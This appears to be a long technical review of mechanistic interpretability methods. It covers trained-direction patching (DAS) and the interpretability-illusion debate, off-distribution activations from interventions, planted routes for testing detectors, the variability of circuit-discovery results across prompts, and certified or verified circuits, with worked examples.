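### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that trained directions will often have disconnected parts, but reject the word "illusion". They regard these parts as a normal result of how networks represent information, and think there is only weak evidence that they mislead researchers in real models.

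They also show that unit 3 can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8 instead of 5, because the length of that vector is less than 1. Scaling it to length 1 gives 5, but then the direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the test, because its connected part points the same way. With either scaling, the test can't distinguish the misleading direction from unit 3 in this network.

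Wu and colleagues obtained nearly the same numbers for GPT-2 as Makelov and colleagues but interpreted them differently. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean little if the model barely preferred one name to begin with. This is less of a concern here because the logit difference started at about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues argue that halving the logit difference is a large effect for one component, because several components usually contribute.

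In an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection here: many directions could produce one memorised answer, so finding one that does shows little about how the model recalls facts in general.

### When part of a state outdoes the whole

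The trained residual-stream direction changed more answers than replacing the entire residual stream did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. When the change to the state is small, or the later computation is linear, the effects of patching directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole if another has a negative effect. In the three-unit network, patching unit 3 raises the output by 4, patching the direction (1, 1, 0) also raises it by 4, and patching (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. These effects sum to 4, the same as the effect of patching all three units.

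One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions partly cancel that effect. An optimiser whose objective keeps rewarding larger changes will search for such a direction. In this network, changing the state along the best one raises the output by 8.3, to 9.3, even though the input that supplies the new value produces an output of only 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with whole-state patches at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, on 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, the trained direction changed the output even though patching the whole state, alone or together with another region, had no significant positive effect. The median effect at these 4,300 was only 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

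To find the cause, they trained directions in the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. With the usual training objective, which rewards any increase in the answer's probability, the median direction had 1.6 to 3.0 times that effect, depending on the model. With an objective that aims for the true effect, directions trained from the same starting points typically came within about 3% of it. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective. Testing on new examples doesn't remove this excess, because the same exaggeration can apply to every example.

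### Harmless and harmful departures

Patching one direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. Suppose its normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) checked how common this is in language models. They examined DAS, reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations. All three produced activations that differed more from normal ones than normal ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues also mention Anthropic's experiments on Claude, some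 of which multiplied feature values by up to 15, as another possible case.

Such departures can be harmless if later layers ignore changes in that direction, or if they respond only to a number's sign and the patch changes only its size. But a patch can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive, much as missingness bias makes a classifier respond to the mask.

In an example from Grant and colleagues, three units each output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network answers "A" if the sum of the outputs is above 0. Class A has two normal states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn the B states into A states, the experimenter adds the average of A minus the average of B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

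| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A", but the patch to (0, 0, 1, 0) does so only through unit 3, which is never active in a normal state. The side effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also supports a third class, "C". After the patch, a context signal just above 0.75 switches the answer to "C", whereas normally the switch takes a signal of more than 1.

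To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the intended values. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering interchange accuracy. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and the researchers had no general way to tell them apart.

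### Planting routes to test the detectors

Researchers don't normally know which route a successful patch took. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by adding their own routes to four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). The two tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

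In each test they planted 24 units in an MLP block after the patched layer. Each unit activates only if its input exceeds a threshold set slightly above the input's highest value on the test prompts. For example, if the input never exceeds 4.0, the threshold might be 4.2. The unit then outputs 0 on every ordinary run on these prompts, so the model's normal answers stay the same, but a patch that pushes the input to 5.2 makes the unit output 1.0.

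The planted units affected the answer in one of four ways:

- They wrote to the residual stream directly.
- They drove one existing neuron.
- They drove 64 existing neurons.
- They drove 128 existing neurons but kept each within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual.

After each patch, the researchers switched the planted units off and computed the answer again. If a successful patch then stopped working, it had succeeded by the wrong route, through the planted units. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in all.

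They first tried to recognise these cases by how far the patched activation was from normal ones. They then tried a method that looks at later layers. For each later neuron, it records the range of values in normal runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the patched run with every neuron clamped to its range:

reliance on abnormal activity = fall in the logit difference after clamping / typical logit difference

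If clamping lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5, and a drop of 2.5 is typical, the result is 1. In another version, the researchers also moved each layer's activity towards its values in similar normal runs before clamping, to catch unusual combinations.

Each score in the table is the chance that a wrong-route success ranks above an ordinary success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

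| Method | Some neurons leave their normal range | All neurons stay within it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Adjusting combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance from typical activations was worse than guessing at identifying wrong-route successes in every model, so these successes tended to look more normal than ordinary ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a planted route, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. A normal-looking patched activation therefore does not show that the answer came by the right route.

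Clamping worked well when neurons left their normal range, partly because of how the researchers defined a wrong-route success. They defined it by switching units off, and clamping does almost the same thing to units that write directly to the residual stream. The last column is a harder test, and results there varied widely. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no method reliably beat guessing. Small differences between scores mean little, since repeating one GPT-2 test on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21.

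### Trained directions and planted routes

DAS often used the planted routes when Liu and Chen ran it on models that contained them. On the pronoun task, with routes that push neurons out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their final logit difference from the planted units. For "is" and "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS used planted routes less often when every neuron stayed in its normal range.

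The researchers also ran a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the 32 directions in which normal activations vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, this version still changed the answer in 8% to 26% of cases with out-of-range routes, mostly through the planted units.

One remedy is to penalise unusual activity in later layers during training. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on out-of-range planted routes from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It didn't fix the problem in restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted routes.

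### Models without planted routes

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, where nobody knows the right labels. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than one typical logit difference. In GPT-2 and both Pythia models, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes for any standard method, and they flagged no whole-activation patches in any of the four models. In Pythia-6.9B, they also barred DAS from using the direction of greatest variation and the direction it had found before, and still flagged none of its 2,232 successes. The model probably represents the information along several directions, as Wu and colleagues had suggested.

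Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four of the main directions barred, about 30% of DAS's successes on "is" and "are" were flagged (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), along with 12% to 14% on pronouns. All the flagged patches were at the last token. They may have succeeded by the wrong route, but the flag does not prove it, partly because self-repair in later layers can distort the result of clamping.

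The low rates in the other models don't rule out hidden routes either. In models with planted routes, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they didn't. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that freezing attention removed 58% of the excess effect of trained directions in the middle of the network, so Liu and Chen's test could miss much of that excess. This may be why Tanyel and Ayvaz found exaggerated effects almost everywhere, while Liu and Chen found almost no wrong-route successes.

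### Whole components and trained directions

Patching a whole component copies every direction, so it can't turn differences in an ignored direction into activity in a dormant one. It can still exaggerate an effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state at two words of a film review in Pythia-410M, the answer moved about 20% further than when they changed the entire input.

Patching a whole component can also hide two real signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block in layer 8 might contain such a pair. They think this is unlikely, because effective directions also exist in a block with random weights and because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare.

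High interchange accuracy shows that a trained direction can control the answer. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, and checking how much of the trained direction's effect remains when attention is frozen.

Makelov and colleagues recommend training directions in the residual stream, which combines what earlier layers have written at a position. Changing their own direction there still had a larger effect than changing the whole state, so training may have exaggerated the direction's importance. Earlier and later attention heads provide better evidence that the model uses this direction. The S-Inhibition heads write along it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 would be identical) with the direction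 that most strongly shifts the Name Mover heads' attention between the two names.

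## Sequence copying: many circuits for one task

A circuit search usually returns one circuit, which researchers describe as the model's mechanism for the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues tested whether other prompts for the same task would give the same circuit. They ran 75 searches for one simple behaviour, copying from an earlier sequence of words. The circuits differed widely in their edges, yet most worked nearly as well on prompts from other searches as on their own.

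### One task, 75 searches

Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened version, it should continue "oak lamp fig river stone cup oak lamp fig" with "river". The words are unrelated, so the model has to find the earlier "oak lamp fig" and copy the word that came next, as Previous Token and Induction heads do. In the corrupted prompts, other random words replace the second copy of the first five, so the ending no longer matches anything earlier in the prompt.

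The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into four frequency bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each model and condition, they took three separate samples of words and ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, on each, which produced 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 samples). They set ACDC's threshold once per model, on the control prompts, so differences between bands can't be due to different thresholds.

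Overlap is again the share of two circuits' combined edges that appear in both.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

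In the largest model, circuits for different bands share little more than a third of their combined edges. Two searches on the same band differ almost as much, so most of the variation has little to do with word frequency. A researcher who found only one circuit per band could reasonably have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Some of the differences are systematic, however, as circuits for rarer words are larger in every model above 70M. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest band contain 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band.

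### What the circuits have in common

A circuit's accuracy falls by only two or three percentage points outside its own band. If the bands relied on different mechanisms, the circuit should do badly there.

Edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions form a strict core. In the largest model, this core alone answers 12% of prompts correctly, compared with 88% for a full circuit. A looser core of edges that appear for at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M. Copying words therefore requires more than the strict core, but it doesn't require edges specific to one band.

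When several edges are interchangeable, ACDC keeps only some of them, and small differences between prompts can determine which. As a check, the researchers ranked the same edges with EAP-IG, the method based on averaged gradients. Edges in the strict core ranked high, but 59% to 84% of the edges unique to one band, depending on the model, ranked too low to enter a circuit of the same size.

Each circuit contains edges that the model needs for the task. When the researchers removed one circuit's edges and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.4% for the others. Unlike a and b in the max(a, b) network, the circuits are therefore not independent spares.

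Some results are harder to explain with a single mechanism. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement supports this explanation, since circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger there and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models. Still, the 20-point gap means that the copying circuits are not fully interchangeable.

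The advantage of two or three points on a circuit's own band is also statistically reliable. The researchers suspect that resampled activations cause it, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. That is weak evidence, since zeros left the three largest models near chance, with little accuracy to compare. With average activations, the advantage in those models was five to seven points, though it varied too much to be statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialised.

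In another experiment, the researchers took the residual stream at the last word of one prompt, put it into a prompt from another band and checked whether the model then output the first prompt's target. In models above 70M it did so at least 94% of the time, as often as with two prompts from the same band. However, these figures come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the residual stream probably contains the answer, so the transfer could succeed even if the model computes the answer differently in each band.

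### A task with two mechanisms

Finding no difference between bands means little unless the same tests can detect different mechanisms where they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, selected by a cue at the start of the prompt. With one cue, the model should find the last word's earlier occurrence and output the word that followed it. With the other, it should ignore the rest of the prompt and output a fixed partner for the last word, memorised during training. In an invented example, "fig lamp oak fig" should lead to "lamp" with the first cue and to "river", the memorised partner of "fig", with the second.

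Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers tested by direct ablation whether the rules depended on different components. In six of the seven, switching off the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not memory, and switching off the MLP blocks there did the reverse.

They then ran the same searches and comparisons on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. These circuits gave the right answer 58% of the time on the other rule's prompts, compared with 50% for a random choice between the two rules' answers.

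The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms. But these rules are very different and the models are tiny, so the result doesn't show that the tests would detect a subtle difference in how a pretrained model handles rare and common words.

### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

The accuracies so far come from an edge-level test, in which only the circuit's edges carry the clean signal. Many studies use a more lenient test that keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit.

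In an invented network, head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Head B passes on A's output unchanged, and head C triples it. The network outputs B + C, which is 4 on the clean prompt. Suppose a circuit contains every edge except the one from A to C.

| Test | What C receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit's edges | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Keep all outgoing edges of the circuit's nodes | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

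The lenient test gives the circuit a perfect score because A has another edge in the circuit, so the test also restores the missing edge.

In real models this can restore a large part of the graph. The largest Pythia model has 80,581 edges and about 400 nodes, so each node has about 200 outgoing edges on average, and the test keeps all of them if even one is selected. In this model, the strict core's accuracy rose by 85 points, from 12% to about 97%, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. A subgraph that can barely do the task may therefore look nearly perfect. A complete circuit has less room to improve because it already reaches 88% with its own edges.

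Makou and colleagues recommend the edge-level score as the main measure. It is the right test for a claim about connections. If researchers claim only that a set of components, such as a list of attention heads, is enough to perform the task, they can test that claim by keeping whole nodes. That test can't confirm any connections they draw between the heads.

### Rival explanations in small networks

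In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with XOR. Equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂.

Now set every component outside a proposed circuit to 0. The circuit {v₁} outputs x₂. So does {v₂, v₄}:

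| x₁ | x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₄ | v₂ XOR v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two circuits share no components, and each matches the network on every input and needs all of its components to do so. They also suggest different algorithms, since one copies x₂ and the other compares the inputs and then undoes the comparison. The network computes both, so the first circuit's smaller size doesn't make it the real mechanism.

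Trained networks can have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every candidate explanation. They either found a circuit and then interpreted it, or proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. Many circuits made no errors, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the network's size.

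A series of posts on the online forum LessWrong shows how far additional tests can narrow the choice of circuit. The author, who writes as unruly abstractions, compared subcircuits of a small network trained on logic gates such as AND and XOR. One post, *How far can observation take us*, calls a subcircuit observationally faithful if it gives the same output as the full network on every input in a chosen set. Subcircuits 34 and 44 tied on this test, even with noisy and unusual inputs.

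The author then changed nodes that the full network and a subcircuit share, and compared how their outputs changed. Subcircuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely. More extreme values didn't help separate the candidates. Most candidates passed when these values were applied inside the subcircuits, probably because the units had reached their maximum output, and both 34 and 44 stopped matching the full network when the values were applied outside.

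*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a clearer test, which patches the whole subcircuit, or everything outside it, in one step:

| Part patched | Clean values into a corrupted run | Corrupted values into a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Subcircuit | Sufficiency: the answer should return | Necessity: the answer should disappear |
| Everything else | Completeness: the answer should not return | Independence: the answer should survive |

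Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only subcircuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence, so the deciding evidence came from patching the parts outside the subcircuit. But the same nodes can be connected by different sets of edges, and the top edge variants of subcircuit 34 all had equal scores. Even for one tiny network and four inputs, the tests narrowed the candidates to one set of nodes but not to one set of edges.

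### Variation with the prompts

Gradient methods also give different circuits for different prompts. According to Anani and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues found that merely paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed EAP-IG's circuits.

One reason may be that EAP-IG averages each edge's score over prompts. Suppose an edge scores 8 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, so its long-run average is 0.8. A sample of ten prompts has a 35% chance of containing none of the prompts where the edge matters, in which case its sample average is 0 and the search leaves it out. Larger samples reduce this problem, but a paraphrase can change which prompts the edge matters for.

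EAP-IG also did much worse than ACDC on the copying task. In the largest Pythia model, EAP-IG's circuits had an accuracy of 2%, while ACDC's circuits of the same size had 88%. With five times as many edges, EAP-IG's circuits reached 60%. The two methods' circuits of equal size had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60, but EAP-IG's circuits didn't show a consistent advantage for their own band either.

Even the number of different circuits depends on the cut-off chosen. Sun compared edge rankings in Gemma-2 across 64 groups of addition problems, one for each combination of one to eight digits in the two numbers. He put two groups in the same family if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which gave about five families. A cut-off of 0.4 gave only one family, and a cut-off near 1 made every group its own family. Differences in accuracy suggest that some of these families are real. But Sun didn't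 test whether one group's circuit works on another group's problems, and the Pythia results show that different edges alone don't establish different mechanisms.

### Tests of a circuit claim

The copying circuits illustrate Miller and colleagues' point that a faithfulness score partly reflects the choice of test. When the excluded edges carried resampled activations, circuits in models larger than 70M averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own bands. With average activations instead, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models, and with zeros it was near chance in the three largest.

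In the XOR network, a small detail of the ablation can change whether a circuit passes. Suppose the experimenter resamples the components outside {v₁} instead of setting them to 0. If all their values come from the same random input, the values cancel and the circuit passes. If each value comes from a different random input, they usually don't cancel, and the output is no more accurate than chance. The same is true of {v₂, v₄}.

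The circuit for comparing years failed strict tests by Shi and colleagues, who use statistical hypothesis tests instead of a single score. One test counts the prompts on which the circuit does better than the full model. For example, if the two performed equally well on 200 prompts, the circuit would do better on about 100, and a count below 86 or above 114 would be unlikely by chance. A count of 130 would therefore be evidence that the two differ. Unlike the completeness test for the "Mary" and "John" circuit, these tests don't require a search through subsets of the circuit.

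A circuit can fail a test and still be useful, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. It can also pass on average but fail badly on particular prompts, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the "Mary" and "John" circuit.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests claims about what the components compute. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which properties of the input each component's output depends on. The researcher then replaces each component's activation with its activation on another input that shares those properties but may otherwise differ, working backwards through the graph. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still show the behaviour.

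For the copying task, a researcher might propose that an Induction head's output depends only on the target word. To test this, they would replace the head's activation with one from another prompt where the target is also "river" but the other words and the position of the match are different. If accuracy stays at 90%, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If it falls to 50%, the head's output also carries other information that later components use, such as the position of the match.

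Passing the test is stronger evidence for a hypothesis when the hypothesis allows the experimenter to change more. Under the hypothesis that a head's output depends on the entire prompt, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so the test can't fail. A hypothesis that passes also may not be the only correct one, as the two XOR circuits show.

### Four ways to make circuits more reliable

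Researchers have responded to these problems in several ways, with very different guarantees and costs.

| Approach | Guarantee | Networks tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep recurring edges (Makou and colleagues) | None | Up to 1.4 billion parameters | Three to five searches, about ten GPU-hours each |
| Group prompts first (Rai and colleagues) | None | Up to 8 billion parameters | Scores for every prompt, then one search per group |
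| Certify stability (Anani and colleagues) | Certified parts stay in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the data | ResNet-101, ViT-B and GPT-2 Small, among others | 1,000 searches per circuit for image classifiers |
| Prove faithfulness (Hadad and colleagues) | The circuit stays close to the network throughout a range of inputs or replacement values | 8 to 72 components | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit, instead of under a second |

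#### Recurring edges

Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on separate samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of the searches select. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by about five points.

The method removes edges that a search kept by chance, but it can also remove edges that matter. If three searches each keep a different one of three interchangeable routes, no route has a majority and the combined circuit loses all of them. The strict core's accuracy of 12% shows how much can be lost by requiring searches to agree. If two of the three searches keep the same route, that route survives, but this may depend more on how the search selects edges than on how much the model uses that route.

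#### Groups of prompts

Unlike majority voting, the grouping method of Rai and colleagues does not assume that one mechanism handles all the prompts. Of their 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, 86 worked in only one direction and 7 worked in neither. A one-way result may mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two partly overlap.

Pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. But the circuits in the largest Pythia model worked across bands with an average overlap of 0.37. The studies used different models, search methods and circuit sizes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but no fixed level of overlap seems to distinguish one shared mechanism from two separate ones. Similar edge scores therefore can't replace testing the groups' circuits on each other's prompts.

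#### Certified stability

The method of Anani and colleagues, which keeps what nearly every search on random subsets of the data selects, works for edges as well as components. It also certifies that parts lie outside the circuit if nearly every search rejects them. It makes no decision about the rest and leaves them out. The guarantee covers a number of additions, removals or replacements r, given by

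r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

where τ is the share of searches that must agree and p is the chance that a subset leaves out any given example. For the photographs, τ was 0.95 and p about 0.6. The formula then gives ln(0.55) / ln(0.6) = 1.17, which is why the guarantee covered only one change. To cover five changes with the same τ, p has to rise to about 0.89, which leaves each search with only 11% of the examples.

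With EAP-IG as the search method, certified circuits for language tasks in GPT-2 Small had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. EAP-IG is fast enough to run many times. At ten GPU-hours per search, 1,000 runs of ACDC would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, although using smaller subsets would reduce this.

A certified circuit can still be one of several that perform the task. In the earlier network, whose output is max(A, B) + direct edge, a search that always tests A first may delete A and keep B every time. The method would then certify B, even though testing B first would have kept A. The certificate covers changes to the data, but not changes to the order of deletion, the threshold or the replacement values.

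#### Proofs over a range of inputs

A circuit can match the network on every tested input and fail on an input almost identical to one of them. For example, if a circuit omits a unit that adds 1,000 × max(0, x − 1.005) to the output, the omission has no effect at x = 1 but lowers the output by 5 at x = 1.01.

To rule this out, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs, to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. They use a similar construction to cover a range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit.

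One of their networks recognises handwritten digits with 31 neurons. They searched for a separate circuit for each set of three images of the same digit. When the search checked only those images, 19% of the circuits stayed within the allowed difference for all small changes to the pixels. All the circuits found with the verifier did, but using it increased the average circuit from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons and the average search time from 0.3 seconds to about 10 minutes. When the researchers allowed pixel changes five times as large, the proven circuits averaged 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

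They can also prove a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. If removing a group of components always breaks faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from that group. For example, if {1, 2} and {3} are two such groups, a faithful circuit needs at least two components. For the digit network, the ordinary greedy search found some circuits as small as the limit allows. The limit holds only for their special tests, in which adding components never breaks faithfulness.

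Verification is too slow for current language models because it becomes very hard as networks grow. Even where it is possible, proving that one circuit is faithful doesn't rule out others. In the XOR network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both correct on all four possible inputs, so a verifier would accept either.
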